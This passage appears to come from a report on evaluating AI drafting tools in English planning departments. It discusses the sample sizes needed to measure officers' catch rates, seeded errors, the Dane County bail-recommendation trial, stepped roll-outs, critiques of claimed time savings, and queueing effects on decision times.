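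Keeping the panel blind may be hard. Mike Kiely recognised a distinct character in another bidder's drafts after reading three or four, and experienced planners could probably learn to recognise PlanAssist's style too. The team could reduce this problem by copying the recommendation and reasons from every report into a standard form.

Double assessment is expensive, and on a live case someone has to decide which report counts. If the officers disagree, a senior planner would need to review the application, which is good for the homeowner unless it makes the decision late. The design also cannot show what happens after officers have used the tool for a year and stopped expecting mistakes.

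### How many faulty drafts a catch rate needs

To measure a catch rate, researchers need enough faulty drafts, however many sound ones they have. The usual formula for the number needed is

n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / w²

where *c* is the expected catch rate, *w* is the margin of error the researchers will accept, and 1.96 is the value for 95 per cent confidence. If officers catch about 60 per cent of faulty drafts and the ministry wants to know the rate to within 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 92.

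If 5 per cent of PlanAssist's drafts are faulty, officers would need to review about 1,840 drafts to see 92 faulty ones. A trial of 100 cases would contain about five. If officers caught three of those five, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their detection rate would run from about 15 to 95 per cent, too wide to show whether officers catch few faults or nearly all of them.

| Drafts reviewed | Faulty drafts, if 5% are faulty | Margin around a 60% catch rate |
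|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | About 43 points |
| 460 | 23 | 20 points |
| 1,840 | 92 | 10 points |
| 6,500 | 325 | 5 points |

The last row is roughly a year of householder applications at the 15 beta councils, so the beta will probably include enough faulty drafts, but finding them will be difficult. Experts would have to check 1,840 drafts against the drawings, policies and objections, which would take one person more than a working year at an hour per draft. The search gets longer as the tool improves, because faulty drafts become rarer. If only 1 per cent of drafts are faulty, the experts would have to check 9,200.

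Experts also miss faulty drafts, but the ministry can estimate how many by having two experts check the same drafts independently. Suppose one finds 12 faulty drafts, the other finds 10, and eight appear on both lists. The second expert found eight of the first expert's 12, or two-thirds. If her 10 were also two-thirds of all the faulty drafts, there were about 15, one more than the 14 they found between them. The true number is probably higher, because a fault that is hard for one expert to see tends to be hard for the other.

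The figure of 92 is also correct only if each draft is an independent test, but results from the same officer are related because they depend heavily on how careful that officer is. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of faulty drafts per officer and ρ measures how alike one officer's results are. If each officer reviews nine faulty drafts and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.8, so the trial needs about 166 faulty drafts and 19 officers. Recruiting more officers is usually better than giving the same ones more drafts.

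Officers may also be much better at catching wrong statements than omissions, so the ministry would need about 92 of each to measure both rates to the same precision. To compare two ways of working, such as reading the drawings before or after the draft, it would need around 150 faulty drafts in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60 to 75 per cent.

### Planting the errors

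Researchers can avoid a long search for errors by seeding them in otherwise sound drafts. They then know where the 92 errors are, so they only need to record which ones officers correct.

The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones. Urbanist Architecture's *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026), an article by an architecture practice, gives realistic examples. An assessment might refer to an upper-floor window that the architect removed in a later drawing, or a summary might leave out a valid objection because the neighbour expressed it badly. The best source would be the faulty drafts that PlanAssist produced during development or shadow running, because they contain real mistakes surrounded by the tool's usual fluent wording.

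The mix of faults in a test also affects the catch rate. Suppose officers catch 80 per cent of wrong statements and 40 per cent of omissions. A test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 60 per cent. If four-fifths of the tool's real faults are omissions, the rate in everyday work would be 48 per cent. Researchers can adjust for this difference only if they report the two rates separately and know how common each kind of fault is, which they could learn from shadow running.

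How often researchers plant errors can also change the result. In a laboratory version of airport baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Later experiments found this low-prevalence effect in trained airport screeners too. A test in which half the drafts are faulty would therefore probably make planning officers look more vigilant than they are at work.

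Planting errors in replayed drafts saves experts from having to search for them, but officers still have to read many drafts if the errors are kept rare. If 5 per cent of drafts contain a planted error, officers have to read 1,840 drafts to see 92 of them. At 20 per cent, they need to read only 460, but the measured catch rate will probably be too high.

Researchers could solve this problem by planting errors in live work, because officers have to read those drafts anyway. Planting errors in 1.5 per cent of 6,500 applications would provide about 98 test cases. Airport X-ray systems similarly add a fictitious weapon to the image of a real bag from time to time, then notify the screener that it was a test.

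An error planted in a planning report to test whether staff catch it could end up in a legal decision, whereas a false image on an airport screen disappears when the test is over. If a planted measurement led a council to approve an extension, the neighbour would lose light because of an experiment she knew nothing about. The council could revoke the permission before the extension was finished, but it would normally have to pay compensation. A wrong refusal would delay the homeowner by months. Councils should not accept these risks just to get a better estimate of how often staff catch errors.

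Seeded errors therefore belong in replayed cases, unless the software can reliably remove them before any decision issues. The software would have to block the report when the officer clicks "approve", show her the planted error and make her correct it. Even then, officers act on drafts before they approve them. An officer who reads that a drawing is missing may email the applicant the same morning, so researchers would have to avoid planting errors of that kind. Officers who know about the block may also come to rely on it, although it can stop only the errors that researchers planted.

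To protect officers' interests as well, researchers should tell them in advance that some drafts will contain planted errors, though not which ones, and let them decline to take part. Researchers should report results for groups of officers and keep individual scores from managers. If managers can see individual scores, officers will have good reason to hunt for the planted errors, and the trial will measure how well they do that.

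Replayed cases can address most of the concern behind live seeding, which is a serious one: real errors already go through uncounted, so refusing to test doesn't protect residents either. If officers catch only half of the planted errors in a replay, where they are probably more alert than usual, the ministry already knows their review is a weak safeguard. Live seeding would be worth considering only if officers did well in the replay and the ministry wanted to rely on that result.

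### Judges with and without a risk score in Dane County

Seeded errors can show whether officers catch faults, but a council also needs to know whether the tool improves decisions overall. The most direct way to test this is to randomize which cases get the tool. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this kind in the criminal courts of Dane County, Wisconsin.

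When the police arrest someone there, a judge holds a short first hearing. She can release the person on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, or impose cash bail, which the person must pay to get out. The judge tries to predict whether the person would miss a court date or commit a new crime if released without a deposit.

The Public Safety Assessment is a formula that uses nine factors, covering a person's age and criminal history, to produce separate risk scores for failing to appear, new crime and new violent crime. It does not use race or gender. A fixed rule then combines the scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail. The researchers had the recommendation calculated for every case but gave it to the judge only in cases chosen at random, so the two groups of cases should otherwise have been alike. The published analysis uses interim data on 1,891 cases.

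| Judge's decision | Formula's recommendation | Judge without the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge with the recommendation (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more often. Yet they imposed cash bail at almost the same rate, in 25.6 per cent of cases with the recommendation and 25.2 per cent without it. The recommendation seems to have changed who got cash bail more than how many people did.

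To find out whether those changes were improvements, the researchers had to deal with the selective labels problem. When a judge releases someone on a signature bond, the court later learns whether he comes back, but when she imposes cash bail, nobody can know whether he would have come back without it. Judges impose cash bail on the people they consider risky, so the missing outcomes are not a random sample.

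Random assignment gets around this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and judges release 750 of them on signature bonds. Without the recommendation, 600 of those released return to court and 150 don't. With it, 610 return and 140 don't, so the judges make ten fewer mistaken releases. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would return if released. Since the judges release ten more of these people when they have the recommendation, they also impose cash bail needlessly on ten fewer. The recommendation therefore prevents 20 mistakes per 1,000 cases. We can calculate this difference without knowing how many people in each group would return, or how many mistakes the judges made in total.

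Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges made mistaken decisions at essentially the same rate with or without the recommendation. This doesn't prove the recommendation was useless, since chance could have hidden a small benefit, and the modest rise in agreement suggests that it changed few decisions. But anyone who measured only how often judges followed the recommendation would have seen an increase and might have mistaken it for success. The share of PlanAssist's drafts that officers approve could be misread in the same way.

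The researchers could also compare the judges with the formula acting alone, although it never decided a case. Cases where the judge and the formula agree do not affect the comparison, because both are right or both are wrong. Where the judge released someone whom the formula would have given cash bail, the outcome is known. It is unknown only where the judge imposed cash bail and the formula would not have, which was 9.4 per cent of the cases decided without the recommendation. The researchers can assume first that all those people would have behaved well and then that none would have, and the truth must lie between the two results. Their own method produces the narrowest range the data allow.

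Even with this uncertainty, the formula alone was worse than judges at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, whether or not the judges had its help. Its recommendations were harsher than the judges' decisions and would have led to more needless cash bail. The researchers also tested decisions by a large language model, and these were worse than the judges' too.

The method assumes that the arrested person does not know whether the judge saw the recommendation, because that knowledge might change his behaviour. The analysis also leaves out other conditions that judges can set, such as drug testing. And a judge who sees the recommendation in some cases may learn from it and decide the others differently, which would understate the difference between the two groups.

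### Randomising planning applications

A council could run a similar trial with PlanAssist by having software randomly select half of the applications as they become valid. The tool would draft a report on every application, but officers would see the drafts only for the selected half. The other half would amount to shadow running. The team could also store the tool's recommendation in every case and later compare officers alone, officers with the tool and the tool alone. Including the tool alone would be useful even though the government promises that an officer will always be involved, because it would show what residents might lose if officers' review became a formality in making "near instant" decisions.

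With 6,500 applications, such a trial would have a good chance of detecting some fairly small changes. If officers refuse 10 per cent of applications without the tool and 13 per cent with it, the trial would need about 1,770 applications in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. Splitting the year's applications at the 15 councils equally would put 3,250 in each group, nearly twice as many as needed.

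Deciding which refusals were mistakes is harder. The Dane County data included an outcome for everyone the judge released. Planning appeals cover only some refusals, and their results may also depend on how well the officer's report argues the case. If PlanAssist produces more persuasive reports, inspectors may uphold more refusals even though the decisions are no better than before. The Dane County calculation depends on the assumption that the tool affects the outcome only through the decision, and that assumption would then be false.

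A blind panel could fill the gap by reviewing a random sample of finished reports from both groups, including approvals. This removes the selective labels problem, because the panel can give an opinion whatever the council decided, but the results depend on how good the panel's judgement is. The panel would also need to read about 1,500 reports from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the share of reports with a serious fault from 5 per cent without the tool to 3 per cent with it.

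Officers who see drafts on half their cases may start to write all their reports in the same way. The council could prevent this by randomly assigning officers, instead of cases, to work with or without drafts, but that needs many officers because some are quicker or stricter than others. With either method, the council should count every case in its assigned group, even if the officer ignored the draft. Otherwise officers could leave awkward cases out of the tool's results.

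### Three groups of councils in the PlanAssist beta

In a stepped roll-out, groups of organisations receive a tool on different dates, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. This design can measure effects on a whole planning department, which randomising individual cases cannot do. For example, if the tool frees officers to clear a backlog, applications handled without it will also move faster.

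The PlanAssist beta already has roughly the right shape, because its 12 new councils will join in three groups. If each group had four councils and the groups started four months apart, the year would look like this:

| | Before the beta | Months 1–4 | Months 5–8 | Months 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Without | With | With | With |
| Group 2 | Without | Without | With | With |
| Group 3 | Without | Without | Without | With |

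Suppose the average decision time in the first group falls from eight weeks to six during the first four months, while in the two waiting groups it falls from eight to seven. New national rules and extra staff probably explain one week of the improvement, and the tool explains the other. From the ninth month every council has the tool, so no comparison group remains. Barnet, Camden and Dorset are of little use as a comparison because they have worked with the prototype since May 2026.

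This reasoning is much safer if the ministry chooses at random which councils go first. If it starts with the councils that are readiest, they will also tend to have the best digital records and the keenest managers, and the tool will get some of the credit for both. OKdiario and Urbanist Architecture both report the plan for three groups, but neither explains how the ministry will form them or set their starting dates. The ministry may be planning to randomise them. If it isn't, it could still easily do so until the first group starts, because all 12 councils will get the tool and only the order would change.

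Before the beta begins, the ministry should also publish how it will measure officers' time, decision times, refusal rates and faults in finished reports. In June, MHCLG Digital said that it would extend testing if the prototype showed "clear benefits and value in practice", and that any wider roll-out would depend on the evidence, but it did not define a clear benefit. With a dozen possible measures and several ways to calculate each, at least one result will almost certainly improve during the year. Publishing the measures in advance would prevent the ministry from choosing the flattering results afterwards.

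Even a well-run stepped roll-out has only 12 councils to compare, so one unusual council can change a group's average. The tool will also change during the year, so the last group may receive a noticeably different version from the first. Comparing councils also cannot measure the catch rate, because those still waiting have no drafts in which to catch errors. The ministry would have to measure it separately by giving officers in each group replayed drafts with seeded errors, after a month of use and again several months later. Meanwhile, the waiting councils could run the tool in shadow, which would show how well it handles their policies and drawings before any officer relies on it.

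### An evaluation plan from four other authorities

In *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning*, Malmqvist and Barber (2026) give a fairly detailed plan for evaluating another planning tool, which they helped develop. The tool finds personal information in planning documents so that staff can remove it before publication. It also fills in details such as a document's title and date, and checks that site plans have a north arrow and a scale. Four British authorities, which each receive between 2,000 and 6,000 applications a year, began piloting it in autumn 2025. Barber works for Arcus Global, and the tool runs inside that company's planning software.

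The developers rightly recognise that the main danger is a missed item, so they report recall separately for each kind of personal information. In an earlier test on 440 documents from two authorities, the tool found 97 per cent of names, 94 per cent of addresses and 92 per cent of signatures. The developers also say plainly that all their published results come from this test, which took place in a controlled setting, and not from everyday use.

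Overall recall was 96 per cent, but one document can contain many items. If the tool finds each item independently with that probability, it will find all ten items in a ten-item document only 66 per cent of the time. Safety then depends on the officer noticing what is missing. The software lists the items it has found and asks her to confirm each one, which draws her attention to the list, but a telephone number that the tool missed appears only in the document.

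The developers measured how long staff took per document, how easy they found the software to use and what share of its suggestions they accepted (92 per cent). The plan includes no group working without the tool during the pilot, no deliberately inserted errors and no measure of the share of errors staff caught. The reference answers came from documents that planners had already prepared for publication, and usually only one planner had determined each answer. If that planner overlooked a signature, the scoring did not penalise the tool for overlooking it too.

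During the pilot, staff give extra attention to cases that the model marks as uncertain. This is a sensible way to improve the tool, but it will not uncover the items that the model confidently missed. Someone has to check a random sample of documents from beginning to end to find those.

Malmqvist and Barber leave long-term use and effective human oversight to future research, but their tool would be unusually easy to test. The software keeps a permanent log of what it suggested and what the officer selected. Researchers could insert invented telephone numbers and signatures into copies of old documents, leave some of them off the tool's list of suggestions, and use the log to count how many of these the officers added. The test would not put anyone's real information at risk, and the result would not depend on anyone's judgement about what makes a good decision.

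## Do the time savings seen in trials carry over to everyday work?

Time savings seen in trials usually carry over only in part. A tool may cut the time an officer spends on one task by 60 per cent, but she has other work to do on the same case, so her total time on it falls by a smaller percentage. The applicant's wait also depends on how many other cases the officer has and how long neighbours have to comment. In an overloaded department, the wait could fall by a larger percentage than the officer's time. A saving on one task is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of how much the officer's total time or the applicant's wait will fall.

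### From three minutes a document to 26

When the Prime Minister launched Extract in June 2025, the government said the tool digitised a planning record in three minutes, at least 95 per cent less than the one to two hours it typically took by hand. The figures came from trials at Exeter, Hillingdon, and Nuneaton and Bedworth councils, according to the UK government's *PM unveils AI breakthrough to slash planning delays* (2025). The government concluded that Extract could process around 100 records a day. At three minutes each, that would take five hours, leaving little of the day to check them.

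i.AI later measured how long the checking takes. For *Extract evaluation*, its researchers watched officers create records with and without the tool. Extract usually produced a draft in one to three minutes, though some took ten. If the draft was good, the officer then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing and correcting it. At that rate, 100 records would take her between 8 and 33 hours, even if every draft were good.

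The manual work also took less time than expected from the launch figures. i.AI put it at 15 minutes to two hours per document, with most taking around 40 minutes. It estimated that a good draft saves 60 to 80 per cent of this time.

A simplified version of i.AI's model shows how i.AI reached its overall figure. Suppose an officer has three typical documents, each of which would take her 40 minutes by hand. Extract produces good drafts for two of them, and she finishes each in ten minutes. i.AI assumed that a poor draft saves no time, so the third document still takes 40 minutes. She spends one hour instead of two, a saving of half. The full model, which allows for the variety of documents and drafts, gives a saving of 40 to 55 per cent.

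i.AI describes its confidence in this estimate as "low", because it observed only a small number of users, in test conditions. It also had no data on how long people take to repair a poor draft. It thinks its assumption is too pessimistic, since most poor drafts contain something worth keeping. If the poor draft in the example saved ten minutes, the overall saving would rise to 58 per cent. But an officer may also waste time on a bad draft before she gives up on it. If she lost five minutes that way, the saving would fall to 46 per cent.

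Officers will probably get faster with practice. They may also check less carefully when no researcher is watching, which would look like a bigger time saving. If councils report a 70 per cent saving next year, the ministry should find out whether the drafts have improved or the officers have stopped reading them closely.

By June 2026, MHCLG had i.AI's estimates but used the more dramatic comparison in its launch post. It wrote that officers can spend up to two hours on a record, and that Extract can do the same work in two minutes for some document types. This compares the longest manual time with the average machine time and leaves out the time needed for review, which the ministry describes as crucial in the same post. The ministry also reported that councils had processed over 1,000 documents in the first few weeks, but gave no timings from this everyday use.

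### A saving of 255 hours, once

i.AI calculated that a council with about 600 planning documents, roughly the average, would need 515 hours to digitise all of them by hand and 260 hours with Extract. The difference is 255 hours, or about 25 minutes a document. The council saves this time only once, because it doesn't have to digitise the same document again.

Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning*, mistakenly turned this into a saving of around 255 hours "a year". The government's press release, *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, gives the 255 hours without calling them yearly, as did The Times, judging by the summary in MHCLG's *Coverage of AI planning tools announcement* (2026). But the press release also describes the 255 hours as "down from more than 500", which confuses the hours saved with the hours still needed, because the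 two figures are almost the same.

Mistaking i.AI's estimate of 255 hours per council for an annual saving would give 1,275 hours over five years, five times the estimate. Councils would still save some time on new tree orders, but a council that digitised 20 a year would save only eight or nine hours annually.

Even 255 hours is probably too high for the average council, because the 600 documents include some that councils have already published. Nationally these make up 20 to 25 per cent, and leaving them out reduces the saving to roughly 200 hours. A council that never planned to digitise its old tree orders saves no time at first, because digitising them with Extract is extra work, even though it takes half as long as doing it by hand. It may still be worthwhile, because officers can then find the records more quickly when they assess applications.

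The government separately estimates that planning officers spend 250,000 hours a year manually checking these old documents, or about 43 minutes for each of England's 350,000 applications. Neither press release gives the source of this estimate or how much of the time Extract would save. In its summary of the Press Association's story, the ministry says Extract cuts all 250,000 hours. That can't be right, because officers will still need to look up the digital records and sometimes open the originals.

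### What civil servants did with 26 minutes a day

Two evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI tool built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, offer some evidence on whether saving time leads to more work getting done. Twelve government organisations gave it to 20,000 staff from October to December 2024. These staff saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025).

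The Department for Business and Trade took part with 1,000 licences and also ran its own study. That study, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), found no robust evidence that time savings were making staff more productive.

The 26 minutes came from a survey towards the end of the trial, in which the Government Digital Service asked users how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. Users chose a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts took the midpoint of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged the 7,115 answers.

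This figure comes from respondents' guesses, made from memory, about how long weeks of emails and meetings would have taken without Copilot. Nobody timed the work, and there was no comparison group. The respondents also seem to have used Copilot more than other licence holders did. Only 2 per cent of respondents had never used it, while about 20 per cent of all licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If that 20 per cent saved nothing, the average for all licence holders would be about 21 minutes, even if everyone else saved as much as the respondents.

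The Department for Business and Trade asked its Copilot licence holders to keep a diary for one week in November, recording each task they used Copilot for, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The department analysed diaries from 300 people, a response rate of 32 per cent. The times were still people's own estimates, but they were for particular tasks done that week.

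People also recorded in the diary whether they had used Copilot's output and whether they would have done the task without it. If someone spends half an hour using Copilot to make a picture for a presentation that would normally have had none, it has added half an hour to her work, even if drawing the picture by hand would have taken longer. The department therefore counted unused outputs and extra tasks as time lost. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from two hours to 0.6 hours, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour. The saving on drafting documents, which people mostly had to do anyway, fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3.

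The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Multiplying the department's adjusted saving for each kind of task by the number of times people recorded it gives about 610 hours for the week, or around 25 minutes per person per working day. This is almost the same as in the larger survey. Without the adjustments, the daily saving would be nearly an hour per person. The department warns that its findings are not comparable with other departments' because their aims and methods differed, so the close match may be partly luck.

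The department also tested the diary estimates by watching 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. An analyst scored the work without knowing who had used the tool.

| Task | Average time with Copilot | Average time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4.0 |
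| Making PowerPoint slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot users made their slides almost eight minutes faster, but the slides were far less accurate, so a trial that measured only time would have counted this as a success. Copilot users were slower at data analysis, although people had reported in their diaries that it saved them time on this task. Each average comes from only two or three people, so one person who was unusually good at Excel could have produced the data analysis result. The large time saving on summarising reports is more encouraging for a planning tool, because officers do a lot of similar work, but it is based on just three people with Copilot and two without.

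There is even less evidence on productivity. The department asked six people without Copilot licences, five in a focus group and one by email, and they had not noticed colleagues with licences getting more done. But the department acknowledges that productivity gains were not a key aim of the evaluation and that it collected limited data on them, so the study doesn't show that Copilot failed to raise productivity. Saving time also doesn't always mean that work such as deciding planning applications gets done sooner. Some users told interviewers that they had spent the saved time on more strategic work, while others had gone to training sessions or taken a walk at lunchtime.

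### Swindon's 63 per cent

News Anyway reported that the government cited a 63 per cent fall in administrative time at Swindon council when publishing its guidance on AI in social care. The figure comes from a 2024 trial of Magic Notes, which drafts assessments from recorded conversations. According to Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024), 19 social workers and a support officer used it in 184 meetings over about four months, roughly nine meetings each.

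The council reported that the time taken to write up a Care Act assessment, which establishes what care an adult needs, fell from four hours to one and a half. This 62.5 per cent cut is almost certainly the source of the 63 per cent figure. If so, the figure covers the paperwork for one kind of assessment, and the time social workers spend on other administration may have fallen by much less.

The council did not say in its announcement how it timed the work. Socitm's *Magic Notes for adult social care*, a case study from a professional body for public-sector technology staff, mentions baseline studies of time savings and surveys of practitioners. That suggests a before-and-after comparison, perhaps based on staff's own estimates. Beam, which sells the tool, calls the evaluation independent in *Swindon Borough Council's experience of giving time back to social workers* but doesn't name the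 evaluator. It also says that write-ups used to take "up to four hours". If four hours was the longest time and three was typical, the saving would be 50 per cent.

The average conversation fell from 90 minutes to 35 (the government reports 30). Social workers may have saved some of this time by not stopping to take notes. But the drop is so large that the trial may have included simpler cases than usual, which also take less time to write up. If the cases were as difficult as usual, residents got 55 minutes less with their social worker, although the council had promoted the tool as a way to give them more time.

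In Somerset Council's trial of the same tool with 20 staff, the percentage saving was smaller when measured over more of the job. Staff submitted assessments and reports 65 per cent faster, but their total weekly administration fell by 46 per cent, according to the council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool*. Practitioners reported saving around 11 hours a week, which would be about 30 per cent of a 37-hour week, still a very large saving if their estimates are right.

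The effect on budgets can be even smaller. Solihull council set a savings target of £50,000 for full use of Magic Notes, according to a case study by CIPFA, the public finance accountants' body, titled *Solihull Metropolitan Borough Council*. That is roughly the cost of employing one social worker. The council expects greater efficiencies later, and may reasonably prefer having staff see more people to cutting posts.

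### Why a small saving can shorten a long queue

In the earlier example, PlanAssist cut the time an officer spent on key tasks by 58 per cent, which reduced their total work on a householder application by 35 per cent, from five hours to 3.26.

The effect on the queue can be much bigger. In the simplest model, one officer handles cases in the order they arrive, they arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. The average time from a case reaching her to her finishing it is

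W = S / (1 − ρ)

where *S* is the average working time per case and *ρ* is her load, the share of her working hours that cases take up.

If she is busy 95 per cent of the time, W is 5 / 0.05, or 100 working hours. She works on the case for five of those hours, and it waits behind other cases for the remaining 95. With the tool, she is busy 62 per cent of the time (0.95 × 3.26 / 5), and W falls to 3.26 / 0.38, or about nine hours. The average number of cases on her desk falls from 19 to fewer than two. A 35 per cent cut in her work per case reduces the time each case spends with her by 91 per cent, because the queue almost disappears.

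The improvement is much smaller if she wasn't overloaded to begin with:

| Officer's load before the tool | Average time before | Average time with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 working hours | 9 working hours |
| 90% | 50 | 8 |
| 80% | 25 | 7 |
| 60% | 12.5 | 5 |

These results assume that the officer is the bottleneck and the council neither cuts staff nor gives her more work. If her manager gives her extra cases until she is again busy 95 per cent of the time, the average is 3.26 / 0.05, or 65 hours, and the benefit to each applicant shrinks to 35 per cent. A council short of money may well do this. Real planning departments also have several officers, who can share a queue and give priority to cases close to their deadline. The model therefore can't predict how long applicants in Barnet or Dorset will wait, but it shows why the benefit depends so heavily on how busy officers are.

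It also shows that careful checking need not delay applicants much. If the officer spends an extra hour on every case comparing the draft with the drawings and objections, she uses up more than half of the time the tool saved, and each case takes 4.26 hours. Her load is then 81 per cent, and the average time is about 22 hours, which is longer than nine hours but less than a quarter of the original 100. A manager who wants shorter waits therefore has little reason to discourage officers from checking properly.

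### The neighbours' three weeks

PlanAssist does not shorten the three-week consultation period. At 37 hours a week, 100 working hours is about 2.7 weeks. If the officer starts her part only after the consultation closes, the homeowner waits 5.7 weeks without the tool and 3.2 weeks with it. That is a 43 per cent cut in the homeowner's wait, compared with 91 per cent for the officer's stage alone.

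Cases may instead join the officer's queue on the first day, while neighbours are still commenting. Much of the time in the queue then does not delay the homeowner's decision, because the council has to wait for the consultation to close. In the same model, about a third of applications would still be unfinished when the three-week consultation ended. Assuming the officer could issue the others as soon as it closed, the average wait would fall from 3.9 weeks to 3.0, a cut of just under a quarter.

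The government wants to reduce the average wait from eight weeks to four. If three of those weeks are fixed, the other five have to shrink to one, a cut of 80 per cent. That is possible if cases spend most of the five weeks waiting for an overloaded officer. It is much less likely if they are waiting for a conservation officer's advice or an architect's revised drawings. Eight weeks is also the normal legal time limit, so some officers may finish cases close to the deadline because they have no reason to finish sooner.

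The ministry can find out how long each stage takes by recording five dates for each application in the beta: when it arrived, when it became valid, when consultation closed, when the officer started work and when the council decided. The arrival date matters because the eight weeks begin only once the application is valid. If PlanAssist detects a missing drawing on the first day instead of two weeks later, the homeowner could get a decision two weeks sooner, but the official decision time would not change.

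## What can a few councils and a few months not show about national use?

A trial in a few councils over a few months is too small to reveal rare errors and too short to reveal gradual changes in how officers work. The councils that volunteer may also differ from the rest. Once every council uses the same tool, applicants and objectors have more reason to tailor their submissions to it. Better measurement during the trial would not solve these problems, because they concern places and years that the trial does not cover.

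### No errors in 100 cases

If experts check 100 of PlanAssist's drafts and find no serious error, the true error rate could still be about 3 per cent. At that rate, there is about a 5 per cent chance that 100 drafts would all be free of serious errors (0.97 to the power of 100). Statisticians call the general form of this result the rule of three: if *n* independent cases contain no errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate runs from zero to about 3/*n*.

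A 3 per cent rate of serious errors across the 151,900 householder applications that authorities decided in the year to March 2026 would mean about 4,600 faulty drafts, or over 7,000 on the government's higher count of applications. The rule gives only an upper limit, so the real number could be far lower. To lower that limit to one error in 1,000, the experts would need to check 3,000 drafts and find no serious errors, and the limit would still allow about 150 faulty drafts a year.

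The upper limit on the failure rate is much higher for less common types of case. If ten of the 100 applications involve a protected tree and the tool handles all ten correctly, it could still fail on up to 26 per cent of such applications.

Medical researchers often face the same problem when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to collecting evidence on treatment harms, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harms, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the experts notice only 60 per cent of serious errors, finding none in 100 drafts is equivalent to finding none in about 60 drafts checked perfectly, so the ceiling rises from 3 to 5 per cent.

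### Three hundred cases from three councils

The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent, but applications to one council have a lot in common. The same officers handle them under the same local policies, and the same few architects draw many of the plans. If PlanAssist works well on Barnet's first 50 applications, it will probably work well on the next 50, so testing it on those adds little information.

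Researchers measure this resemblance with the intra-cluster correlation, written ρ. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes*, a study of the same problem in medical clinics, defines it as the variation between clusters divided by the total variation. Here each council is a cluster. A ρ of zero means councils do not differ, and a ρ of one means every case within a council turns out the same way.

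The formula given earlier for officers' catch rates, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, also applies to councils, with *m* as the number of cases per council. Its result is called the design effect. With 100 cases in each of three councils and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95. Dividing 300 by 5.95 gives about 50, so the 300 cases carry about as much information as 50 independent ones. If none of the 300 contains a serious error, the ceiling on the serious error rate is about 6 per cent, twice as high as for 100 independent cases.

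Adding cases from the same three councils barely helps. However many they supply, the total can never be worth more than 3/0.05, or 60 independent cases. Adding councils helps a great deal:

| Trial | Cases | Equivalent number of independent cases | Highest likely error rate if no errors are found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 councils, 100 cases each | 300 | 50 | 6.0% |
| 3 councils, 1,000 cases each | 3,000 | 59 | 5.1% |
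| 15 councils, 20 cases each | 300 | 154 | 2.0% |
| 15 councils, about 433 cases each | 6,500 | 288 | 1.0% |
| 300 councils, 1 case each | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |

A year of applications at the 15 beta councils would therefore measure the national error rate about as well as one application from each of 300 councils. The beta has other advantages, such as letting the ministry watch officers get used to the tool, but its 6,500 cases provide less evidence about national use than a sample of that size would suggest.

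The value of 0.05 is only an illustration. Nobody has published a ρ for errors in planning drafts, and a trial that finds no errors cannot be used to estimate one. According to *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients*, design effects do not transfer easily from one setting to another. If ρ were 0.01, the 300 cases would provide as much information as about 150 independent cases.

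Some faults affect only certain councils. Suppose 20 of 300 councils use records software that strips the measurements from drawings when it exports them. PlanAssist would then misjudge extensions there and work normally everywhere else. A trial in three councils chosen at random would have an 81 per cent chance of missing all 20. Even with 15 councils, the chance would be 35 per cent.

### Councils that volunteer

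These calculations treat the trial councils as a random sample, but councils choose whether to take part. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015), the economist Hunt Allcott measured how much that choice can matter, using 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. The trials tested letters in which Opower, an American company, compared a household's energy use with its neighbours'. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict how much energy the letters would save at the next 101, and the prediction was substantially too high.

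Each of the first ten trials properly measured the effect in its own area, and the results agreed, but they gave a misleading forecast for the rest of the country. Energy companies in environmentally minded areas tended to join sooner, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters. Companies also started with the households that used the most energy and had the most to save.

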